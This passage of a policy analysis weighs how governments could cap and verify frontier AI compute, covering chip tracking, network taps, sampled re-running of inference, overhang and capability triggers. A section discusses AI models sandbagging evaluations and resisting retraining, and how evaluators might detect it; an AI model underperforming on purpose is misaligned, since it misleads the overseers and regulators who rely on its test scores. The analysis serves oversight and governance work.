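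### A coalition or a deal

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Under his September plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, with government support. Their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. The United States would keep its controls on chip exports throughout.

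Export controls protect the lead that makes a slowdown possible, but they may make a later deal harder. Kokotajlo worries most about smuggling, because if the Chinese government does not know where all the chips in China are, it cannot prove that it is keeping a promise, even if it wants to. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues against relying on a closed group, because a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escapes control, would threaten people inside and outside the coalition alike. Lifland argues that if safety takes many years of slower progress and the American lead provides about one, the remaining years have to come from an agreement with China.

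Amodei and Lifland could therefore accept the same estimate of the lead and still disagree about a treaty. A national cap might gain the extra year that Amodei thinks could make a large difference, but not the decade that others think is needed to solve the problem.

They also weigh the two dangers differently. Davidson fears that a decisive Chinese advantage would probably produce a single global dictator, but still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship. Someone who thought a takeover unlikely could reasonably conclude the opposite.

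Lifland would have the United States pause before negotiating, partly to show China that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Kokotajlo has moved towards this view and now thinks *AI 2040* might have done better to begin with domestic regulation. China's demand that rules bind American companies first gives some support to starting at home, and a cap with audited figures would be one way to meet that demand.

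## Checking compliance between rival governments

An auditor inside an American company can compare its chip log with suppliers' invoices, question its staff, and rely on a court to punish lies. An American inspector in China could rely much less on these checks, because the government running the data centre could also control the suppliers, the staff and the courts. Chinese inspectors would have similar doubts about the United States. A treaty between the two countries therefore needs evidence that even a well-prepared state would struggle to fake.

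Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into parts. Inspectors have to establish that:

- **declared work follows the rules**, so that a job reported as running a permitted model really does run that model;
- **known data centres do nothing else**, so that the declared work accounts for all their chips' time;
- **nobody has a large hidden data centre**, or many small ones that work together.

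A government that wants to cheat needs only one gap in verification, since it can do all its forbidden research there. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, a scope that would exclude most universities and small firms. They point out that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as nuclear agreements do. Inspectors would then not always need to find the forbidden work itself.

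### Finding the chips

Inspectors can search for hidden data centers or track AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable. Developers can spread one training run over many sites, and a covert site may be hard to detect, but advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor.

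A chip registry could work like this:

1. Chip designers and factories report the serial number of every AI chip they make.
2. Sales and shipping records link each chip to a buyer and an address.
3. Inspectors visit the address, compare the serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed.
4. Owners report every chip they sell, move or scrap, and inspectors return at random to check.
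5. Any chip that nobody can find counts as undeclared compute.

These checks need no new technology, and inspections could begin as soon as governments agreed to admit inspectors. The records would be weakest for smuggled chips and for chips a country makes itself. Chinese-made chips would not appear in Nvidia's customer records, so inspectors would need access to the factories that make them.

Newer chips could also report where they are. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of that key the main security problem, because a thief could use it to make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

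Most existing chips are hard to hide because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, they are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. But even if governments found 98.5% of all chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

The table shows what hidden chips could do if someone gathered them at one site. It assumes each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs at 35% of its peak 8-bit speed.

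| Hidden H100s | Share of the world's compute | Power needed | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.025% | 7 megawatts | 11 months |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 28 megawatts | 12 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1.5% | 420 megawatts | 6 days |

A site that draws 420 megawatts needs large power lines, substations and cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Grid records and heat from the buildings provide further evidence. But a site that draws 7 megawatts is hard to distinguish from the many ordinary factories that draw as much. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

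Unmonitored chips have become a greater worry. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (December 2026) pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN fears that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to build dangerous AI, or already are. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most capable ones may have used more.

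A hidden project would also need good algorithms. Final training runs take only a small part of a frontier company's research compute, and a government without the results of that research would have to repeat much of it or steal it. Plan A would make these algorithms easier to get, because it requires companies to publish them.

Under a cap, a hidden project would also have to compete with legal research. If every country devoted 15% of its compute to capability research, the world's declared projects would use 3 million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the hidden project. According to Greenblatt's formula, the hidden project would work at about a third of the declared projects' combined speed if it had as many researchers as all of them together, and at a tenth of their combined speed if it had a tenth as many. Under a total ban, the same hidden project would have no legal competitors,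 so a ban depends more heavily on finding hidden chips.

### Accounting for the known data centres

The basic method for checking a known site is compute accounting, much as in a company audit. Inspectors subtract the chip-hours used by the work they have verified from the site's total and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and inspectors verify 97% of those chip-hours. At the same 35% of peak speed, the other 3% could be used to perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Plan S's limit for a training run. To rule out a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.4% of the site's compute.

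**Current sensors** could show whether chips are doing undeclared work. The best evidence is still Kimpson's experiment, in which a monitor fitted only to data from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. Because the monitor needs no examples of cheating, inspectors would not have to guess how a government might cheat.

At the experiment's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate.

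Training usually occupies many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore an alarm from a single chip. Suppose each server has eight chips and inspectors respond only when at least four in the same server raise an alarm in the same minute. If false alarms were independent, this would happen by chance about once every two months across the whole site. But chips in the same server often do similar work, so their false alarms would probably coincide more often than that. Someone would have to test the method on a large cluster to measure how often.

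The baseline, a recording of permitted work, is a bigger problem between rivals. If the baseline omits a permitted activity, the error is obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator trains a model while making the baseline, the monitor treats the electrical pattern of training as normal. It can then miss hidden training while still raising no alarms during declared work, so the inspectors get no warning that it has failed.

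A hostile government would have a strong reason to corrupt the baseline recording, so inspectors should choose the workloads for it and check what the chips are running. They could also make a second recording on identical chips in their own country and compare the two.

**Network taps** copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world:

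1. The taps compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that enters or leaves.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the original data.
4. A device computes the hashes again. If the operator has changed even one character, they will not match.

The operator has to commit to a record by hashing its data before learning which parts inspectors will examine. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the data, so most of it can stay secret.

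Much of the equipment already exists. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers sell optical splitters in large numbers, and that automated stock trading uses taps that handle 800 gigabits a second or more. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had tampered with a tap and that the operator could not hide messages in, for example, the timing of the traffic. Equipment that removes such signals would be less disruptive on external connections than on the faster links between AI chips.

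**Limits on communication** restrict how much data groups of chips can exchange. Conventional training on a large cluster requires chips to share model updates constantly, while a chatbot sends and receives mostly text. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, and one update to a model with a trillion of them takes up a terabyte at one byte each. Sending that update over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours. The same connection could carry about 2.5 million tokens of text a second.

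Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Inspectors could enforce this without seeing the operator's code. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), support the idea that such limits can block training while allowing inference. MIRI favours a halt to frontier development, and its researchers also drafted Plan S.

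Limiting communication between servers may do little to slow reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes stronger measures that governments could add, such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes or re-running enough of a site's outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data. The essay suggests that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, if they could find one at all. Governments could use that year to develop better verification.

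This is a reasonable argument for several layers of checks, but the year is a guess, and it assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for new algorithms. Advocates of pacing fear such a speed-up most. Erasing memory also currently takes too long. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Removing large storage drives from the racks might cut the time to under an hour, still too slow to repeat every few minutes.

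### Re-running a sample of the work

Network taps preserve a record of the work, but inspectors still have to check that the record is accurate, which they can do by repeating a small random sample of the computations.

For inference, the operator first gives the inspectors a hash of each permitted model. When the inspectors select a response to check, the operator loads the model and the original prompt onto a secure computer. The computer runs the model again, compares the result with the selected response, and needs to report only whether the check passed.

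Suppose a data centre answers a billion requests a month and the inspectors re-run one in every 10,000. If the operator falsified 30,000 responses, the chance that the sample would contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%.

Even if each repeat took ten times as much compute as the original, the checks would use only 0.1% of the site's inference compute. The operator would have almost no chance of falsifying a large share of the traffic undetected.

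Running the same model twice does not always give the same answer, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking a model's output that allows for this. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines these random choices. The method gives a trusted copy of the model the same seed that the provider used, then compares the copy's predictions with the tokens the provider returned. A few small differences are normal, but larger ones suggest an error, a different model or tampering.

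Inspectors also have to combine re-running with the other checks. Re-running can show that a permitted model produced a particular response, but it can't show what chips were doing if they produced no output. Inspectors would need the compute accounting to show that those chips had no time left for training.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and tap design. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways to hash network traffic on ordinary processors and on specialised network hardware. The pilot is an important step from theory to equipment, but one rack is a tiny fraction of a frontier data centre. Amodo would also benefit if governments bought such systems.

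The startup Lucid Computing has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to try to defeat. According to Amodo, that team controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Its results should be more informative than those of a demonstration in which everyone wants the equipment to work.

### Building the checks into hardware

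Some AI chips already include security features that could help with verification. Secure boot lets a chip start only approved software. Confidential computing encrypts a workload so that even the machine's owner cannot easily read it. It can also produce a signed statement of which code is running, which inspectors could compare with the operator's declaration.

Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips could eventually check compliance with a smaller margin of error than any other method. But companies designed today's versions mainly to resist ordinary commercial threats, and a government can take chips apart in a laboratory. A chip supplied by one side might also contain a hidden weakness that only that side's engineers know about. Making chips secure enough for a treaty might mean redesigning them and replacing many of those already in use.

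Another option is to put a secure processor next to an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, nobody has a version ready to install across frontier data centres.

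Washington and Beijing may not have to trust the same advanced AI chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the powerful computers that re-run work from the small devices that compute hashes, compare results and control what information leaves. Each government would secure its own small devices, which are simple enough to examine closely. This seems more practical than relying on a shared chip, though the two governments would still have to agree on how all the parts fit together.

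### Inference first, training later

Under inference-only verification, monitored chips may run permitted models but may not train anything. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, notes that *AI 2040* recommends developing inference-only verification first and verified training later.

The order makes technical sense because an inference request is short and needs only a model and a prompt, so inspectors can rerun it with little compute. They can also approve a list of models once and check that the data centre uses no others. People could continue to use AI during a pause in training, which would make the pause much less disruptive.

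Training verification must establish that a run used the agreed data, code and amount of compute. In one approach, the operator commits to the code and data in advance and saves the model at regular intervals. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved version to the next, and compare the results. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has falsified a tenth of them, repeating 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified interval and uses about 3% of the original compute.

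In practice, re-running part of a training run is much harder than re-running a conversation. Inspectors need a secure cluster large enough to train a frontier model for a while, and tiny rounding differences can grow with each step. They also need access to the training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while concealing what the operator is really doing.

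A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. Such audits could reveal a model that is more capable than an agreement allows, but only after someone has trained it. They also depend on capability tests, which a developer might try to influence.

Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. The warning is fair because an inference-only rule suits a pause in training better than a slowdown. Governments that wanted to allow some training would have no reliable way to police it, and might have to choose between a complete halt and no limit. Plan A also needs a way to verify training once the initial pause ends. Inference-only verification is still a sensible first goal,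 as long as engineers start work on training verification early enough to have it ready when governments want to use it.

### Why a percentage cap is harder to verify

The difficulty of verification depends on the rule. It is easiest when the inspectors need to look for only one thing.

| Rule at a monitored site | What would reveal a violation | What inspectors need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Any significant computation | Whether the chips are off |
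| Inference only | Any training or unapproved model | Which model the chips are running |
| 15% research compute cap | More than 15% of compute used for research | What all the compute was for |

During a shutdown, inspectors can disconnect the power, seal the racks and watch them with cameras, all without seeing any models or code. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

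A research compute cap allows some training, so signs of training are not in themselves evidence of a violation, as they would be under an inference-only rule. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to measure the compute used for all research, including research spread over several sites, and show that the total exceeded the limit.

Rival governments would also have to count inference that helps with research. Re-running a request can confirm which model answered it, but not who benefited from the answer. An American auditor might interview the customer, but a hostile government could set up a fake customer with its own bank account and staff.

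Small percentage errors also matter more at the scale of a country. Suppose a country with 5 million H100-equivalents agrees to a 15% cap, which allows it to use 750,000 for research. Larsen and Dean can be read as saying that company audits could limit the error to 6 percentage points. Here, an error that large would leave another 300,000 undetected, as many as the AI Futures Project thinks governments might fail to find worldwide. A government could probably also hide more than a company could.

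*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expresses doubt that checking only overall figures, such as the share of compute used for training, would be enough. Inspectors need evidence about the individual workloads behind those figures for the figures to be reliable.

Governments could make a percentage cap easier to check by physically separating the chips. They might put 15% in designated research centres, where any research is allowed, and allow only inference on the other 85%. Inspectors would no longer have to measure the exact amount of training, since any training outside the research centres would be a violation. It would still be difficult to prevent AI agents in the inference centres from doing research. The treaty could limit who may use those agents or require the most capable ones to run only in the research centres.

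That arrangement would sacrifice some flexibility. For instance, a company could not use idle research chips to serve customers during a busy week without asking the inspectors. But a simpler rule may be worth the lost efficiency when governments do not trust each other.

### What is ready

The UN's brief on verification lists the amount, location and allocation of compute among the things that people could check today or in the near future. The table suggests that checking amount and location is more realistic than checking allocation.

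| Method | State in late 2026 | Main difficulty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records, inspections and cameras | Usable now | Governments must grant access |
| Satellite images and power records | Usable now | Small sites may look ordinary |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Witnesses may be loyal or afraid |
| Limits on communication | Prototypes | New training methods may need less communication |
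| Network taps and hashing | Parts on sale, systems in development | Both sides must trust the installation |
| Sampled re-running of inference | Pilot on one rack | Protecting models and conversations |
| Current sensors | Laboratory experiment | Clean baselines and false alarms |
| Memory wipes | Early tests | Too slow and incomplete |
| Secure AI chips | Some features on sale | Resisting attacks by a government |
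| Verified training at frontier scale | Research | Secrets, scale and repeatability |

Estimates differ on when the technical methods could be ready. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring system in Plan A would take one to two years. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations that are building the technology, which gives him unusually good contact with the field but also an interest in its success. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules about the work inside data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

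A first inference-only system could plausibly be ready in one to two years at sites where the operator allows inspectors to install equipment. A system that could withstand a determined government would probably take longer, because engineers would have to build it, let skilled attackers find its weaknesses, and then fix them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on the remaining problems. They think several independent methods could eventually be combined, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely.

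Until then, governments would rely more on human sources. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective. A scientist in an authoritarian country would face much greater danger than an employee reporting an American company, and might need a way to leave the country with their family. Intelligence agencies could also look for hidden projects without the other side's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal their evidence in a dispute.

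### Secrets and costs

Inspectors with enough access to catch cheating may also be able to steal a company's models, algorithms or customers' private conversations. Governments would be even more reluctant to open military data centres to inspection, but exempting those sites would give a government a place to exceed the cap undetected.

If the inspectors supply the computer used to re-run workloads, they can trust its results, but the operator may fear that it will leak secrets. If the operator supplies it, the inspectors may suspect that it produces false results. Keeping the computer in a sealed room with very limited connections would reduce the risk of leaks. If only 1,000 bits a second could escape, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a one-page description of a new algorithm could still escape in under half a minute.

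Cryptography might make this choice unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that a permitted model produced a response without revealing the model's parameters. Inspectors could reduce the computation required by asking for proofs of only a random sample of responses. But the proofs cover only the traffic the operator has recorded, so inspectors would still need network taps and a way to find undeclared chips.

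Verification equipment could also be abused. A device that can stop a chip from breaking the rules might let a foreign government switch off a country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, examining taps and sensors carefully before installation, and restricting verification to large-scale compute. These precautions reduce the danger but may slow the response to a real violation.

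The running costs look manageable. Inspectors would re-run only a small sample, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports that software that makes results repeatable reduces performance by about 5%. If an hour on an H100 is worth $2, a 5% loss at a site with 100,000 of them would cost $240,000 a day, compared with $4.8 million a day for shutting the site. Replacing insecure chips or redesigning data centres could be much more expensive, and operators would also have to store enough data to answer the inspectors' challenges.

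Governments could run a joint trial to learn more about the costs and risks. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could start with a few racks running a public model, so that a leak would do little harm to either side. Each government would operate one set of racks and try to hide forbidden training from the other's inspectors.

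## Adjusting and lifting a cap

Chips and algorithms keep improving while a government restricts AI training or research. Improvements that companies cannot use build up into an overhang, which they can use quickly when the restriction ends. A government that adopts a cap therefore has to plan how to change and end it.

### Overhang in chips and algorithms

Suppose a government freezes frontier training runs for a year but lets all other research continue. For illustration, assume that algorithms improve threefold in that year, so a company needs a third of the compute to train an equally capable model. Assume also that the same money buys 1.35 times as much computing power by the end of the year. When the freeze ends, the company's old budget buys about four times as much effective training compute as before the freeze (3 × 1.35 ≈ 4). If a research cap had held algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold,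 the same budget would buy about twice as much as before the freeze (1.5 × 1.35 ≈ 2).

Without the freeze, the company would have gained the same factor of four over the year, through a series of models that people could test and get used to, but after the freeze it can make the whole gain in one training run. The jump under the research cap equals about six months of normal progress.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms (illustrative) | Effective compute for the same budget after a one-year freeze | After a two-year freeze |
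|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, with a research cap | 2× | 4× |
| 3-fold | 4× | 16× |
| 10-fold | 14× | 180× |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most, but researchers don't know it well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software progress as a whole, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. Much of this progress may come from better training data. Companies could keep preparing data during a training freeze, but a research cap would limit that work too.

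Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design in a very small run and a twenty-sixth in a run 30 times as large. If a freeze kept companies' runs from growing, they would not get further gains of this kind until their first larger run after it ended.

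A research cap reduces the overhang only if research compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume this in their model of time horizons and report limited experimental evidence consistent with the model. But *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if AI is close to automating research, pausing improvements in software efficiency while chips accumulate can greatly increase the top speed of later progress, because companies can run more automated researchers once they have them. A research cap carries this risk unless the government also limits chips or lifts the cap slowly.

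The history of other technologies gives little support to fears of a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technical progress that found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as war diverted industry, then rose rapidly for two years from 1963, once drivers could get jet engines. Even then it did not quite regain its old trend. A commenter on the article proposed the naval treaties between the world wars, which preceded a huge American shipbuilding programme. But the Second World War explains much of that programme, and the article's author considered the tonnage data too unreliable to use.

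AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a restriction completely, and because investors and skilled people leave a restricted field. Suppliers also improve their products more slowly when they lose a major customer. This effect would be weaker under a research cap than under a full pause, since AI companies would still buy chips to serve customers. They could also quickly switch those chips to research, which makes overhang more likely in AI than in most of the technologies in the search.

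### Slowing down at the right time

felipecalerof argues that a slowdown helps only if it lasts through what he calls a critical window, the range of capabilities at which preparation does the most good. For the risk of losing control of AI, this is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones and use them to speed up safety work. For unemployment, it may be when AI first starts to displace workers and governments have both the evidence and the political support to act.

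Suppose AI would normally take 12 months to pass through this range. A six-month pause that ended before AI reached the range would at best leave those 12 months unchanged. If companies were still catching up after the pause and progress ran at 1.5 times its normal speed, society would have only eight months. Developing AI at half speed throughout the range would give society 24 months.

Time in this range is useful only if people use it well. The longer it lasts, the more chances thieves have to steal models and the more time less careful developers have to reach the same capabilities. Preparation also has diminishing returns, and researchers may eventually need somewhat more capable models to learn anything new. As the overhang grows, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it and each has more to gain from cheating. felipecalerof therefore prefers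 a limit that lets capabilities rise slowly.

He thinks a full pause could be better under any of these conditions:

- Harm rises very suddenly with capability.
- Preparation does not become much more useful as dangerous capabilities get closer.
- No good warning signs show where the dangerous capabilities begin.
- Preparation takes so long that only a complete stop provides enough time.

People who favour a long international halt, such as Scher and colleagues, tend to believe the last of these.

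### Starting now or waiting

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time there is an Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all software engineering. In August, some of its members thought starting immediately would clearly be good, while others considered it neutral or only slightly good. They all supported a moderate trial.

The main argument for waiting is that an early cap adds more time before the Automated Coder than after it. If most of the danger comes later, much of the delay is wasted. An early cap could also use up some of the American lead over China.

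But a government that plans to wait may never act. Officials could change their minds, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones while they debate whether it has reached the planned one. Starting early sets a precedent and gives auditors practice. Amodei also wants to slow down now, partly because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026.

felipecalerof sees merit in starting with a weak limit that voters and companies would accept more easily, and tightening it if the evidence calls for it. But a government with the power to slow AI might use that power when it is the wrong tool. IFP similarly warns against creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

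The disagreement matters less than it did in August, because the AI Futures Project now expects AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, and setting up audits could take much of the remaining time. A government that wants a working cap by then would have to begin the audits now, and could start with a mild limit while it decides how strict the cap should be.

### Ways to change the cap

| Method | What changes the cap | Main advantage | Main weakness |
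|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A date | Companies can plan | Ignores new evidence |
| Automatic trigger | A measurement that crosses a threshold | Acts quickly | The measurement may be wrong |
| Agency's judgement | A decision by officials | Can use any evidence | Slow and open to lobbying |
| Extra compute for an approved safety case | Auditors' approval of one company's evidence | Rewards safety work | Approval may rest on weak evidence |

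A schedule could raise the cap a little every quarter. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* prefers a gradually rising ceiling to one that ends on a set date. A schedule works badly if AI progresses much faster or slower than expected, so felipecalerof would let officials override it.

He also suggests automatic circuit-breakers, since central decisions may come too slowly. To detect an intelligence explosion, a regulator could combine several signs, such as how much AI speeds up researchers, how much compute goes to internal research and how fast test scores rise. IFP thinks thresholds agreed in advance might also help people compromise, because someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate would not expect the restriction ever to apply.

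But triggers can come too late. Westover compares waiting for danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver thought. This objection is much weaker if a moderate cap is already in force and the trigger only tightens it.

Westover's doubts about safety cases also apply to giving a company extra compute when its safety case is approved, because auditors would face the same pressure to approve weak arguments. A mistaken approval would do less damage here, since the company's allowance would grow only by a limited amount.

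A sensible design would raise the cap slowly on a schedule and include triggers that can tighten it automatically. Loosening it faster than scheduled would require the agency to make a decision and publish its reasons. It makes sense for tightening to be easier because companies can later make up the progress lost to a mistaken tightening, but a mistaken loosening might be impossible to undo.

### Measuring capability

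A trigger needs a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Such an index can track progress over years, whereas a single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. The project might focus the measure on dangerous abilities, especially automating AI research, and would include some private tests that companies could not train for. Evaluators would also have to test models that companies use only internally.

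Short-term changes in an index can mislead. Suppose a score normally rises by 12 points a year, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. Over three months the expected rise is 3 points, but the standard error of the difference between two measurements is about 2.8. About one time in seven, progress would appear to have at least doubled in speed even if its pace had not changed. Measuring over a full year would almost eliminate these false alarms, but a year may be too long to wait during an intelligence explosion.

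Whether a cap is tightened can also depend on whose benchmarks the trigger uses. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its recent models had established a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A trigger based on Anthropic's results might have tightened a cap that summer, while one based on Epoch AI's would not have.

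If high scores lead to a tighter cap, a company has a reason to make its models underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this in two ways. They could briefly train a copy of the model on AI research tasks. A large, sudden improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research records for training that taught the model to underperform.

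A model might also underperform without anyone training it to. The company's records would then show nothing suspicious, and a model that resisted the extra training might keep its score low. Evaluators could compare the model's test results with its work inside the company. If it fails research tasks in the test but completes similar ones for the company's engineers, the regulator should base the cap on the better performance.

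### Evidence for lifting the cap

The cap proposed by Larsen and Dean is a bridge to a more durable policy, so it could end when a better rule replaces it. Ending all restrictions would take much stronger evidence. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* names three things that safe development depends on, and each suggests a test for lifting the cap:

- **Safety progress.** Developers can build the next level of capability safely. For example, they reliably find faults that a separate team has hidden in their models.
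- **Risk evaluation.** Assessors can predict danger. Their written forecasts for the last few models turned out to be right.
- **Capability restraint.** The government could slow development again if something went wrong, because the auditors and their legal powers would stay in place.

Time alone would not satisfy any of these tests. felipecalerof warns that a new dangerous range may appear after society has passed the first, or that the danger may never fade, in which case a permanent speed limit might be necessary. Progress could also slow as good ideas became harder to find, and the overhang would then disappear without a jump.

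Some people worry that AI development would never recover from a pause. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on investors' momentum, which would be hard to restore. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. wolajacy's fear is nearly the opposite of the fear of overhang, since a collapse in investment would leave fewer new chips to release when limits were lifted. A research cap seems less likely than a full pause to cause such a collapse, because companies could still earn money from customers.

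### Releasing stored-up compute

If the government suddenly lifted a 15% cap, Larsen and Dean's example company could return to using 66% of its compute for capability research, a 4.4-fold increase, as soon as it moved its chips. If the government instead let the share double each year, the company would reach 66% after a little over two years. Even then, with a fleet that triples every year, research compute would grow sixfold a year during the release, compared with threefold if there had never been a cap.

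The use of better algorithms should be limited separately, because a company could apply all its stored improvements in one training run. After the one-year freeze in the earlier example, the government could let effective training compute double, wait three months while evaluators tested the resulting models, and then let it double again. The company would use the fourfold overhang in two steps, and the government could stop after the first if the tests went badly.

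### If the rule collapses suddenly

A government may not get to choose how its cap ends. AI Impacts notes that a limit on training could expire without renewal, a court could strike it down, or a new government that feared a foreign rival could repeal it. The damage from an abrupt end would depend on the type of cap. If a fixed cap of 150,000 H100-equivalents ended after two years in which a company's fleet grew from 1 million to 9 million, the company could suddenly increase its research compute about 40-fold.

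It might not be able to use all of this at once. AI Impacts points out that companies learn from each training run how to carry out the next, larger one, so a huge jump in scale would probably waste some compute. But a company that had done some research while the cap was in force would be better prepared than one that had stopped completely.

A long international agreement could leave a much larger overhang. Davidson's article for Forethought considers Plan A, under which governments hold back software progress from about 2030 while the world's compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Davidson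 doubts that Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres would prevent this.

Davidson leans towards holding back chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would struggle to get rid of valuable data centres once they were built. The drawbacks are that secret projects can copy software more easily than chips, and that very large models with human-readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more efficient models without it.

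Limiting chip production would be a drastic precaution for a national cap that lasts a year or two. Congress could instead put a gradual phase-out in a separate law that would take effect if the cap expired or a court struck it down. Companies could then increase their research only in steps, even after the cap was gone.

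## Why voluntary or weaker measures are expected

Many people who follow AI policy expect something milder than a binding cap. Leicht fears a flawed version of pacing, and thinks governments will try it fairly soon because the speed of progress will start to frighten people. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a modest share of their compute to safety because this "can happen", and admits that it is far less than advocates of caps want. Kokotajlo says his colleagues at the AI Futures Project give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance.

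The forecast is that when the Congress elected in November ends in January 2029, no American law will set a numerical limit on the compute a company uses for capability research and enforce it with audits and penalties. A law that only required companies to report their compute or imposed a 90-day waiting period would be consistent with this forecast.

A cap adopted later might miss the period it is meant to cover. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predicting full automation by 2028.

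### What is on offer

The most prominent proposal from inside the industry is Amodei's list of five principles for legislation.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
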